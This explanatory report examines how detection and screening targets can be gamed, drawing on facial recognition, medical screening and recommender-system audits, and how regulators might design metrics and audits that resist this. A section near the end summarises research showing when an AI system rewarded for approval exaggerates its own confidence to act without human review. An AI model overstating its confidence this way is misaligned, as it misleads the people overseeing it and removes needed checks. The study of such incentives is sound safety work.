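The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm from Idemia and planned to try it out in police work in early 2026. The same laboratory tested it on the same volunteers' images. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that at cutoffs from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's own scale, the software found the right person every time and made no false matches.

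This is a real improvement, because the old software had no such range. Even at a much lower cutoff, where 5% of searches for people outside the database returned a false match, the researchers reported a significant difference only between age groups. But the volunteers included only 60 Black women, and a perfect result for 60 people can't rule out a problem that affects one in 25.

Poorer images could also narrow or eliminate the range in which the software makes no mistakes. Police would then again have to choose between missing suspects and accepting false matches. In its separate *Summary* (2025) of the new software's test, the Home Office says it will monitor fairness and that the police can consider changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". The police could therefore lower the new cutoff to get more leads, which is why they restored the old one.

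### False alerts per face and per alert

Live facial recognition searches crowds for wanted people. Cameras, often mounted on a van, scan everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist. If a face matches an entry with a score above the cutoff, officers nearby get an alert and decide what to do.

POST reports that the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, and made 962 arrests. It gives the false-positive rate as 0.0003%, which is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. With 10 false alerts, that rate implies that the cameras scanned roughly 3.3 million faces. Dividing the 10 false alerts by the total number of alerts instead gives 0.48%, about 1,600 times as high.

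Both figures are correct, but they measure different risks. Someone who walked past the van had about a 1 in 330,000 chance of setting off a false alert. An officer who received an alert needed to know how likely it was to be wrong, which was about 1 in 200. Both numbers are reassuring here. But if the cameras had scanned the same crowds and produced the same 10 false alerts when only 20 wanted people walked past, instead of 2,067, a third of all alerts would have been wrong. The false-positive rate would still have been 0.0003%. A force that reported only the rate per face would seem to be doing equally well in both cases.

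SoundThinking's false-positive rate of 0.36% for gunshot alerts is a share of all alerts. A rate per sound would be lower, because most of the sounds its sensors pick up are not gunfire and never lead to an alert. The evidence for the 0.36% figure is much weaker than the evidence for the Metropolitan Police's similar rate of 0.48% per alert. An officer can check a facial recognition alert by asking the person for identification, but a false gunshot alert may leave nothing to check.

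The low rate in London also depends on the cutoff, which was 0.6 for the force's 2024–25 figures. In an earlier laboratory test of its software, false positives increased at 0.58 and 0.56, and an imbalance between ethnic groups began to appear, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Ten false alerts are too few to show whether such an imbalance exists on the street. The force's figures also don't show how many wanted people walked past without setting off an alert.

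Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, is suing the Metropolitan Police after its cameras wrongly identified him. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. A limit on false alerts per face does not limit the total number of false alerts, which grows with the number of faces scanned. Cameras in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024, which would mean about 14 false alerts at London's rate. In January 2026 the Home Office announced plans to buy 40 more camera vans. At the same rate, scanning 100 million faces a year would produce about 300 false alerts.

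## What should a target count?

A company can often meet a target without reducing harm because the target covers only one kind of error, or because the company can influence which people and events count. Regulators and buyers can prevent some of this by limiting both kinds of error, specifying which people and events count, weighing one error against the other, or measuring something closer to the harm itself. These changes usually require a larger trial, a longer wait for results or an argument about values.

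### Two pass marks instead of one

Requiring a minimum specificity as well as a minimum sensitivity limits how far a developer can lower the cutoff. The trial of IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease, set both, and Abràmoff and colleagues describe sensitivity as the safety criterion. They argue that a false alarm should not lead to needless treatment, because an eye specialist examines everyone the program refers. That reasoning fits the slightly lower minimum for specificity (82.5%, against 85% for sensitivity), but it would not apply to a tool whose alarms lead straight to treatment.

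The second mark also makes a good tool more likely to fail. The researchers planned for 149 people with the disease and 682 without it, to give the program at least an 85% chance of passing each test if it performed as they expected. The two tests used different people, so the chance of passing both could be as low as 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%.

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several measures, because gaming several at once is harder than gaming one. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. This is management advice rather than experimental evidence, and it suits a staff review better than a product approval. A good product that had to meet seven independent thresholds, with an 85% chance of meeting each, would fail about two times in three. Thomas and Uminsky advise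 against combining the measures into a single score, but a regulator eventually has to approve or refuse a product, so it must decide whether a strong result on one measure can make up for a weak result on another.

With paired pass marks, a high specificity can never make up for a sensitivity just below the mark, and this can produce odd decisions. In a screening program for 10,000 people, 100 of them ill, a tool with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 97% would find 84 cases and raise 297 false alarms. A tool that only just met the IDx-DR marks would find 85 cases and raise about 1,730 false alarms. Only the second tool would pass, though it would find one more case and raise over 1,400 more false alarms.

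### Rules for who counts

Pass marks for both sensitivity and specificity offer little protection if the developer can choose which people the figures include. When the screening tool gave no answer for 500 people who were hard to classify, both figures rose. Pavlou and colleagues recommend reporting unclear results in a separate row, as in this table for the screening tool.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
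|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 83 | 750 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 8,660 |
| No answer | 10 | 490 |

A reader can calculate sensitivity as 92% (83 out of 90) or 83% (83 out of 100), so the target has to specify in advance which figure must reach the pass mark. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes using a separate table for invalid and missing results, so that a failed photograph isn't confused with a borderline score.

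Without a fixed rule for what to count, the developer can choose the most favorable figure. In a pooled analysis of heart scans that Pavlou and colleagues cite, counting unreadable results as errors gave an AUC of 0.93, while other ways of handling them gave 0.96 to 0.99.

Exclusions can also make it unclear whether a result is too high or too low. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, the chatbot agreed exactly with the reference software for 55 of 84 intensive-care patients, or 65.5%. The researchers had left out 17 patients for whom the reference listed no interaction in its two most serious categories. Including them would put agreement anywhere from 54.5%, if the chatbot disagreed with the reference on all 17, to 71%, if it agreed on all of them.

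The most useful rule for the denominator is probably to include every eligible person who arrives during a set period. Pavlou and colleagues compare studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. One that recruited patients this way found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Others that recruited differently reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92% to 100%, perhaps because they left out complicated or ambiguous cases. The drawback of this rule is that trials for uncommon diseases must be large. If a disease affects 1% of people, a trial would have to recruit about 15,000 people to include the 149 cases that the IDx-DR researchers wanted.

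Fixing the reference standard is also expensive. Doctors could biopsy a random tenth of the people the tool cleared, but in the screening program that would mean 893 biopsies to find one or two of the 15 missed cases. It is cheaper to keep the tool's own output out of the reference standard. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of scans for blocked brain shunts (tubes that drain fluid) in which the reference was the surgeons' decision to operate. The surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding, so the scans were checked against a decision they had influenced.

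### Net benefit

Net benefit combines both kinds of error in one figure, so a better result on one can make up for a worse result on the other. It starts from the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would want treatment or follow-up, which statisticians call the threshold probability. This is a judgement about harm, not the tool's cutoff. If a patient is undecided at a probability of 1%, then one chance in 100 of catching the disease must be worth 99 chances in 100 of needless follow-up, so one case found is worth 99 false alarms. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a 5% threshold, which means that untreated disease is 19 times worse than unnecessary treatment. For a threshold probability p and a test on n people:

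net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

The table gives the formula's results per 10,000 people for three cutoffs in the screening program and for following up everyone. Cutoffs are usually compared with following up everyone and with following up nobody, which has a net benefit of zero.

| Cutoff set for a sensitivity of | 5% threshold (19 false alarms per case) | 1% threshold (99 per case) | 0.5% threshold (199 per case) |
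|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51 | 66 | 68 |
| 85% (original cutoff) | 33 | 75 | 80 |
| 95% | −35 | 70 | 83 |
| Everyone followed up | −421 | 0 | 50 |

At the 1% threshold, the original cutoff finds 85 cases and raises 990 false alarms, which subtract 10 from its score, leaving 75. The lower cutoff finds 95 cases, but its 2,475 false alarms subtract 25, leaving 70. A developer who lowered the cutoff to reach a sensitivity of 95% would therefore worsen the score. At the 0.5% threshold, each false alarm counts about half as much, and the lower cutoff scores higher, 83 to 80.

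Some of the other tricks also fail to raise net benefit. Adding 10,000 healthy people whom the tool never flags halves the false-positive rate, but it also halves the net benefit per person, because the tool finds no more cases. Adding 100 people with advanced disease, however, raises net benefit from 75 to about 173 per 10,000. A regulator can prevent most of this increase by calculating net benefit at a fixed prevalence, though the inflated sensitivity would still raise it to about 83.

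Discrepant resolution (rechecking only the disagreements) would distort the result even more, raising net benefit from 75 to 176 in the earlier example. A regulator that uses net benefit therefore still needs strict rules for recruitment and the reference standard.

### Who sets the exchange rate?

The main objection to net benefit is that someone has to decide how many false alarms one case is worth. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are usually unknown and impossible to measure. Researchers can ask people to choose between imaginary tests, but the answers vary widely.

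Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked patients and health professionals to choose between two versions of a CT scan for bowel cancer. One version found an extra cancer for every 5,000 people screened but raised more false alarms, and the researchers varied the number of false alarms to find where each person's preference changed. The median patient accepted 4,250 false alarms to find one more cancer, while the median professional accepted 1,250. To find one more person with polyps, they accepted 22 and 6.

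The patients' true limit could be higher, because 4,250 was the most the survey offered and 27 of the 72 patients refused to trade at all. But they probably had not fully considered the consequences. The researchers had told them that a false alarm leads to an unnecessary colonoscopy, and that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel. At the patients' rate, finding one more cancer would cause eight or nine perforations. When the researchers repeated the harms to people who had refused to trade, about a third changed their minds.

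If the screening program adopted the patients' rate, the tool would be almost pointless. The best cutoff in the earlier examples, with 99% sensitivity, would have a net benefit of 97.8 per 10,000, compared with 97.7 for following up everyone without the tool.

A larger British survey suggests that many people don't think in terms of an exchange rate between benefits and harms. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave 1,018 people figures for the effects of a lifetime of screening. About two-thirds focused on preventing deaths and strongly favoured screening. The researchers' model predicts that most of this group would choose screening even if it brought only harm. Only about a quarter of respondents weighed benefits against harms.

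The published results imply that, on average, participants valued one prevented death as much as avoiding 100 to 200 false alarms. A prevented death should be worth more than one extra cancer found, since treatment doesn't save everyone. Yet the patients in Boone and colleagues' study accepted more than 20 times as many false alarms to find one extra cancer. The two surveys described different tests to different people, but a gap that large suggests the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Dennison and colleagues conclude that public health bodies have a responsibility to assess the benefits and harms themselves.

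These bodies may also disagree about how many false alarms to accept for each real detection. An insurer that pays for follow-up has a reason to want fewer false alarms than patients do. Police may accept many needless callouts to find one shooting, while residents whom officers stop on the way may not. A regulator can't avoid the question by leaving this number out, because a target for sensitivity alone gives false alarms no weight. New York's gunshot formula even counts them as successes.

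One response is to calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis* does this from 5% to 30%. At 5%, a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as a needless referral to an expert, and at 30%, about twice as bad. If one tool has the highest net benefit across the whole range, people with different values can still agree on it. The software for macular degeneration that Hogg and colleagues preferred made fewer errors of both kinds than clinicians did, so on those visits it would have the higher net benefit however the errors were weighted. Where the best tool changes within the range, as it does in the screening program, the regulator has to choose whose values to use.

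### Measures closer to the harm

Net benefit gives every confirmed case the same weight. Suppose 30 of the 85 people whom the screening tool correctly flags have a disease that would never have harmed them. If those 30 count as false alarms, net benefit at the 1% threshold falls from 75 to about 45. Even 45 overstates the benefit, because treatment usually does more harm than a false alarm. To account for this kind of overdiagnosis, a target has to measure something closer to the outcome patients care about.

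Rex ranks seven measures of colonoscopy by how directly he thinks they relate to preventing cancer. The table lists them from most to least direct, with the main difficulty he describes for each.

| Measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cancers after colonoscopy | Few cases per doctor, and years of waiting |
| Share of advanced adenomas missed | Needs a second colonoscopy straight after the first |
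| Share of all adenomas missed | Needs a second colonoscopy straight after the first |
| Share of patients with an advanced adenoma | Doctors judge size differently, and pathologists disagree about other features |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | More work and cost for pathology |
| Share of patients with an adenoma | No credit for finding a second or third |
| Share of patients with any polyp | Rewards the removal of harmless polyps |

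A measure more closely tied to cancer is not always harder to game. Whether an adenoma counts as advanced depends partly on its size, which doctors estimate themselves, so a doctor could raise their detection rate for advanced adenomas by rounding up. The ordinary adenoma detection rate is less closely tied to cancer, but it counts adenomas of any size, so rounding up would not change it.

Rex considers adenomas per colonoscopy the most realistic alternative to the detection rate, because it gives credit for every adenoma. However, it is unclear how much better this measure predicts cancer. It might also lead doctors to send each polyp to the laboratory in a separate bottle, which costs more. With AI assistance, it could reward overdiagnosis more than the current target does, because every extra tiny adenoma would count.

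Counting cancers would avoid that problem, but it requires far more patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual level of significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with the outcome in the two groups. By this formula, a trial would need about 590 people per group to detect the rise in the detection rate across the colonoscopy trials, from 36.7% to 44.7%. It would need about 11,600 per group to detect the rise in the share of patients with an advanced growth, from 11.5% to 12.7%. To detect the predicted fall in cancers after colonoscopy, from 34 to 23 per 10,000, it would need the 37,000 per group mentioned earlier.

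By the end of the ten-year follow-up, the company would probably have replaced the software several times. Waiting for the cancer results would delay any benefit, but a regulator that relied on the detection rate might approve a tool that prevents few cancers. Counting later cancers is more practical for a product than for a single doctor, because a widely used program could reach 37,000 patients quickly. But hospitals that buy the software may differ from those that don't, so comparing them without random assignment would be less reliable.

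### Scoring the worst version

When a regulator can't observe a harm and has to rely on software that estimates it, the company being tested may be able to present the same harm in a form that scores lower. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem in recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see. British and European regulators increasingly use numerical measures of harmful content to judge whether platforms protect children.

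In Burnat and Davidson's model, a detector gives each item a score from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks. The auditor averages the scores of everything the platform recommends and passes the platform if the average is at most a budget, here 0.20. But the platform often has several versions of the same harmful item, such as a video with a different caption or a hateful post in different words. In one example, the original version scores 0.95 and a reworded one scores 0.15, though both do the same harm. A platform that recommended only the reworded version would average 0.15 and pass, even though everything it showed was harmful.

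To prevent this, the auditor first publishes a list that groups equivalent versions into classes. Every item then gets the worst score in its class, so the reworded version also counts as 0.95. Swapping one version for another no longer changes the average, and the platform can pass only by recommending less harmful material.

The new scores also limit the share of recommendations that can be harmful. In the example, every class of harmful items has a worst score of at least 0.85. If a share H of the recommendations is harmful, the average score must be at least 0.85 × H. A platform that meets the budget of 0.20 therefore has an H of at most 0.20 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.235. With direct scoring, the lowest score for a harmful item is 0.10, so the same calculation gives a ceiling of 200% of recommendations, which sets no limit. The table also shows the results of Burnat and Davidson's simulation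 of a platform that tried to maximise its own gain within the budget.

| Score given to each item | Certified ceiling on the harmful share | Harmful share in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 200% | 100% |
| The average score in its class | 42% | 15% |
| The worst score in its class | 23.5% | 7% |

Averaging within a class also removes the gain from swapping, but it can lower the score the detector gave a dangerous item. Burnat and Davidson prove that giving every item the worst score in its class is the mildest rule that treats equivalent items alike and never lowers a score in this way. The platform's gain, in invented units, fell from 0.82 under direct scoring to 0.67 under the worst-score rule, which suggests that platforms would resist it.

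The guarantee depends on the auditor classifying items correctly. If the auditor puts a harmless item in a harmful class, the platform is penalized for harm it didn't do. If the auditor puts a harmful item in a harmless class, the platform can recommend it freely. Burnat and Davidson allow for such mistakes by adding the labelling error to the ceiling. With a worst score of 0.90 and an error of up to 18% for any item, the ceiling is 0.20 ÷ 0.90 + 0.18, or about 40%. An average error of 18% would not guarantee this ceiling, because the platform could favour items the auditor had mislabelled.

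Making the classes narrower reduces the risk of grouping items that differ, but it can also undo the repair. When Burnat and Davidson applied a stricter test of equivalence to a smaller example, one reworded item with a score of 0.10 was left in its own class, and the ceiling went back to 200%. The method also fails if the detector gives every version of a harmful item a low score. Checking the labels for a class of 20 versions takes about one person-hour if three people each spend a minute on every item.

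All of Burnat and Davidson's tests are synthetic, and they did not audit a real platform. One test borrows its categories from a public set of hate-speech examples, but its scores are invented. Burnat and Davidson also assume that the platform cannot create new versions outside the published rules or lobby to change those rules.

Most diagnostic tools don't come in a similar set of interchangeable versions, but lenders sometimes have such a set when they test a credit model. In the Boston mortgage experiment, a lender could have reported only the split of the data that made its model look fairest. A regulator could instead score the lender on the split with the widest gap in approval rates. The regulator would have to fix the number of splits, because an extra split could worsen the lender's score but never improve it, and a lender free to choose would run as few as possible.

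## How should pass marks, rewards and inspections be set?

A well-chosen measure can still do damage if too much money depends on it, or if the company being tested controls the measurement. Regulators and buyers therefore have to decide how much a company should earn for a good result, how certain the result has to be, what to keep secret and who should do the measuring.

### Strong rewards and unmeasured work

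*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In the model, effort on one task leaves less for the others, so rewarding measured tasks draws effort away from unmeasured ones. A factory worker on piece rates may produce more goods of lower quality, or neglect the machines. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching writing.

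Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours to improve a program that reads scans. The hospital can measure the program's accuracy on clear scans but not on blurred ones from busy clinics. If the hospital pays a large bonus for accuracy on clear scans, the developer will spend all of that time on them. A fixed fee would give the developer no financial reason to neglect the blurred ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure one task well. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same time.

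A fixed fee works only if the developer would do a decent job without a bonus. A regulator also can't easily copy it, because the reward it offers is permission to sell, which may be worth more than any bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe two other tools. An employer who can't measure good work can restrict the activities that compete with it. In a trial, that could mean locking the software before testing starts. An employer can also split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. For example, a hospital could pay a supplier by its results on scans and have salaried staff follow up the patients.

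### A single mark or a sliding scale

With a single pass mark, a developer just below it can gain a lot from a tiny improvement, while one already above it gains nothing from a large improvement. In New York's gunshot contract, for example, the penalty is the same whether the system scores 89% or 50%. A sliding scale that pays a little more for each point gives every developer some reason to improve.

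There is a theoretical case for a single pass mark. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, describe an older result that a contract with two levels of pay can come close to the ideal. They also quote Holmstrom and Milgrom's reply that such a contract requires very precise knowledge of the worker's preferences, beliefs and technology, and can perform badly if the employer is slightly wrong about them. Regulators rarely have such precise knowledge of a developer.

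Replacing a pass mark with a sliding scale doesn't stop gaming. *U.S. News* ranks American law schools by adding up weighted scores under a published formula, with no pass mark. Ederer and colleagues report that schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise the typical student's test score, and created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

Retesting can also benefit a developer about as much under a sliding scale as under a pass mark. For example, a developer could test a tool with a true sensitivity of 85% ten times, with 100 people who are ill in each test, and submit the best result.

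| Contract | Expected payment, one test | Expected payment, best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for a score of at least 90% | $100,000 | $650,000 |
| $100,000 for each point above 80% | $500,000 | about $1 million |

Retesting brings in about $550,000 with the pass mark and $500,000 with the sliding scale. If each test included 1,000 ill people, retesting would bring in almost nothing with the pass mark, because the tool would be very unlikely to reach 90% by luck. Retesting would still bring in about $170,000 with the sliding scale, so a buyer who uses one also needs large tests and a record of every attempt.

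Regulators usually have to approve or reject a system, but they can vary how much use they allow. They could allow a new tool in ten hospitals under supervision, then in more as the evidence grows. Bates and colleagues similarly propose letting profits rise with the evidence, but limiting the number of hospitals doesn't require a regulator that can cap profits.

### Allowing for chance

A pass mark can apply to the measured score or to the lower bound of its confidence interval. The two differ most in small tests. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (Kwon, 2026), a study of AI tools that look for defects in code, checked its scoring method on 12 fabricated claims. The method rejected all 12, so its measured score was 100%, but Kwon gives a lower bound of 75%.

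If the mark applies to the measured score, a weak tool is more likely to pass a small test than a large one. With a mark of 85%, a tool with a true sensitivity of 80% passes 41% of the time in a test with 20 ill people, but less than 2% of the time with 300. If the lower bound has to reach the mark, the developer of a good tool has a reason to run a larger test. The table shows the scores required to keep a tool with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% from passing more than 5% of the time.

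| Ill people in the test | Cases the tool must find | Score needed | Chance that a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 12% |
| 50 | 47 | 94% | 25% |
| 100 | 92 | 92% | 32% |
| 300 | 266 | 88.7% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 869 | 86.9% | over 99% |

The lower-bound rule is fairer to patients, but it makes trials for rare diseases even larger, when they already have to recruit thousands of people. A regulator could set a lower pass mark for these diseases and openly acknowledge the greater risk. This seems better than keeping the mark at 85% and accepting a score from 20 patients.

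The bound also depends on how many independent cases the test contains. Kwon ran each version of the tool three times on each of eight code samples. One version found the planted defect in 22 of its 24 runs, and another in 14. If all 24 runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only 1.7% of the time. But runs on the same sample tended to give the same answer, and when Kwon counted each sample as one case, the figure rose to 6.25%, too high to be statistically significant. Similarly, three photographs of one patient's eye provide less evidence than photographs of three patients' eyes.

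### Uncertain weights

Another way to discourage gaming is to leave the company unsure which measure will count. Ederer and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole subject if they couldn't know what the examiners would ask. Bevan and Hood proposed a similar approach for English hospitals in 2004.

In Ederer and colleagues' model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer doesn't. The employer wants a balance of both. Suppose a hospital wants a program that reads emergency and outpatient scans equally well. It announces two payment formulas. In one, the score on emergency scans counts in full and the score on outpatient scans counts at a fraction k of that rate. In the other, the weights are the other way round. The hospital tosses a coin to choose between them after the developer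 has finished. A developer who dislikes risk will work on both kinds of scan, to avoid a very low payment if the coin lands the wrong way. The remaining gap in effort between the easier and harder task is:

gap = ln[(λ − k) ÷ (1 − kλ)] ÷ [rβ(1 − k)]

Here λ is the effort the harder task takes relative to the easier one, r is how strongly the developer dislikes risk, and β is the rate of pay. The formula holds when k is below 1 ÷ λ. Above that, the developer works only on the easier task. If the harder scans take 20% more effort, lowering k from 0.5 to 0 cuts the gap to about a sixth.

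The drawback of uncertain weights is that the developer will want higher pay for taking the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that an open contract is always better if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, the worker isn't averse enough to risk, or the employer has little need for balance between the tasks. Uncertain weights do best when the two tasks are nearly equally hard, the worker strongly dislikes risk, and the scores contain little random error or tend to err in the same direction. They would probably work better on a start-up with one product than on a large company with fifty, because one unlucky draw of the weights would be a minor loss to the large company.

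### Are companies owed clear rules?

The main objection to secrecy is that a company can't obey a rule it doesn't know. Vague rules can also hide bad decisions from the public. The Home Office, for instance, won't disclose the cutoff police use for face searches, so outsiders can't work out how many false matches to expect.

The coin toss largely avoids this objection because the hospital publishes both formulas and the odds. Ederer and colleagues also considered letting the employer choose the formula after seeing the results. In their model this works at least as well as the coin toss, because the employer can pay less for whichever task the worker favoured. But a regulator with that power could favour a particular company, so a public lottery seems safer.

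*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) similarly argues that chance should help decide whom officials inspect but should not create hidden law. It also argues that companies should receive notice and reasons when an inspection or other safeguard affects them, and should be able to challenge it.

### Random audits in a simulated market

He tested these ideas in a computer simulation. Each market had 80 firms, which chose among seven strategies ranging from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. They learned from their own profits by trial and error and copied successful competitors. The table gives averages from the last part of each of 30 runs. Harm is measured on an invented scale.

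| Rules | Share of firms just inside the legal limit | Harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Clear and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Clear, with regular updates | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Clear, with updates, random audit margins and an outcome check | 38.0% | 0.177 |

The random margins made audits harder to predict for firms near the limit, without changing the expected number of audits. The outcome check let the regulator step in when a delayed and imperfect signal showed too much harm. The full design cut harm from 0.202 to 0.177, but regular updates alone cut it to 0.194.

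In a smaller set of 12 runs, He removed one part of the design at a time. Without the outcome check, harm rose from 0.177 to 0.197. Without the random margins, it rose only to 0.179. A regulator that made a third more audits but used neither measure did little better, at 0.196. In this model, checking what happened to consumers reduced harm much more than randomizing the margins did.

The simulation is weak evidence about real companies. Its single author invented the firms' costs and the harm each strategy causes. Clear rules in the model also change how much harm loopholes do, so part of the rise in harm from 0.175 to 0.202 may be built into the model. Even with high penalties, firms under clear, fixed rules openly broke the law 48.5% of the time, which hardly resembles a market for licensed medical devices. The outcome check's advantage also depends on the regulator being able to see the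 harm, which it often can't in cases of overdiagnosis or an unconfirmed gunshot.

In He's model, the vague rules did slightly better than the best clear ones, so openness may come at the expense of some safety. But the model leaves out courts and legal advice, and so much of what vague rules could cost honest firms.

### Who should do the measuring?

Testers have a reason to please a developer that chooses and pays them. A regulator could instead assign the testers and pay them from fees collected from all applicants. Gasser and colleagues recommend using several evaluators with different incentives, along with independent reviews of whether each measure still tracks the harm. They also want every benchmark to expire unless someone shows that it still works. Possible warning signs include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, or that improve while real-world results don't.

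Testers also need to keep their cases secret and change them. Suppose a tester holds 3,000 scans and draws 300 at random for each attempt. A developer who learned everything about one set of 300 would meet only about 30 of those scans in the next. The tester can reveal less by reporting only a pass or a fail. Changing the cases prevents a developer from tailoring the software to the test, but each new draw also gives the developer another chance to pass by luck, so the tester still has to count attempts.

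After approval, inspectors can check a random sample of the cases the system did not flag. If they check 300 and find no misses, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate among unflagged cases is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

When a disease is rare, a tool can miss a large share of cases even if only 1% of the people it leaves unflagged have the disease. The screening program left 8,925 people unflagged. If inspectors checked 300 of them and found no missed cases, there could still be nearly 90 among the 8,925. Since the tool found 85 cases, its sensitivity could be as low as 49%. To rule out 15 or more missed cases, inspectors would have to check about 1,600 people and find none.

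Inspectors can find more missed cases with the same number of checks by concentrating on people who scored just below the cutoff. Suppose 12 of the 15 missed cases are among the 1,000 unflagged people with the highest scores. A random 300 of those 1,000 would include three or four of the 12 on average, while a random 300 of all unflagged people would probably include none of the 15. Inspectors would still have to check some people with low scores, because a developer could otherwise hide mistakes there.

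All of this requires the operator to keep the cases that its system rejected. Kwon describes a code-review tool that deletes comments it considers wrong without keeping a list, count or log. The remaining comments may look very accurate, but nobody can tell how many of the deleted ones described real defects. Kwon argues that nobody should mark a review as complete until someone has audited the comments the tool dropped.

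### When a system reports its own confidence

Some systems must decide case by case whether to act alone or ask a person. A hospital might let a program sign off a scan without a doctor if the program reports at least 90% confidence. The hospital then depends on the program's own report of how confident it is.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse systems whose training rewards both accurate confidence and approval to act alone. They measure accuracy with the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome. If this were the only reward, the system would do best by reporting its true chance of success. With an approval reward as well, it does better by exaggerating whenever:

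approval reward > accuracy weight × (pass mark − true chance of success)²

With a pass mark of 0.90 and an accuracy weight of 1, a system with a true chance of 0.80 gains by exaggerating its confidence if approval is worth more than 0.01. At a true chance of 0.50, approval must be worth more than 0.16. The incentive to exaggerate is therefore strongest just below the mark, as it is for a developer who retests. A gradual rule, where higher confidence raises the chance of approval, also encourages exaggeration.

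The trilemma is that a system can't always choose the most useful action, report its exact chance of success and act without permission at the same time. On some tasks, the most useful action has a chance of success below the pass mark. An honest report is then also below the mark, so the system doesn't get full approval. With a strict cutoff, it can still achieve any two of the three by asking for permission, exaggerating its chance of success, or choosing a safer but less useful action.

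Exaggeration is slow to detect because it takes many cases. By Lovén and colleagues' formula, detecting reports that are 10 points too high takes about 600 cases, and detecting reports that are 5 points too high takes about 2,400, if the risks of a false alarm and of a missed exaggeration are each 5%.

A common check, comparing a system's average reported chance of success with its actual success rate, can fail to detect gaming. Suppose a system has a 99% chance of success on half its tasks and 85% on the other half, and reports 92% for all of them. Its reports match its overall success rate, and every report clears a 90% pass mark. But the reports no longer help the hospital find the tasks that need a doctor.

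Kwon cites the theorem to support a broader claim, that a threshold on a self-reported number can't be a basis for authority. The theorem applies only when a system's report of its own confidence determines whether it is approved, and the system benefits from approval. It doesn't show that a manufacturer's declared sensitivity is useless, since an independent tester can remeasure it.

Even within the model, a threshold can lead to the right decisions. Suppose a hospital wants a system to act alone only when its true chance of success is at least 0.80, and approval is worth 0.01 to the system. If the hospital sets the mark at 0.90, systems with a true chance between 0.80 and 0.90 will exaggerate and pass. Those below 0.80 will not, because the penalty for exaggerating that much exceeds the value of approval. The hospital therefore approves the right cases despite the false reports. *The Endogeneity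 of Miscalibration* (2026), a companion paper, defines a similar game around the penalty a borderline system would face for exaggerating. Setting the mark this way requires the hospital to know how much approval is worth to the system. It also fails at high standards. To require a true chance of at least 0.95, the hospital would have to set the mark at 1.05, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

A simpler solution is to separate the roles so that whatever reports the confidence gains nothing from approval. Lovén and colleagues list this kind of separation as one solution. Where separation is impossible, a regulator can limit the benefit of a favourable report, as the Basel output floor does for banks.

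### Counting harms that people have to report

Once a product is in use, regulators often rely on reports of harm. But the number of reports depends on both how many harms occur and what share of them people report. If a hospital has 100 harms a year and reports 20 of them one year and 10 the next, the number of reports halves even though patients are no safer.

Stern (2022), in *The Regulation of Medical AI*, matched American medical devices with the FDA's database of adverse events, which are injuries, malfunctions and other problems involving a device. Of the 126 devices using AI that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2020, 9 (7.1%) had at least one report within two years, compared with 15.9% of all devices cleared in that period. Including devices cleared up to 2022 widens the gap, to 3.0% against 13.9%, but many of the added devices had not yet been on the market for two years.

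Stern considers these results encouraging. The 95% interval for the AI devices is about 4% to 13%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But more than nine in ten of the AI devices in the full sample were for radiology, where failures can be harder to notice. Staff can see that something is wrong when a pump fails during treatment, but if a program misses a tumour, the patient may not find out for a year, and the doctor who read the scan may get the blame.

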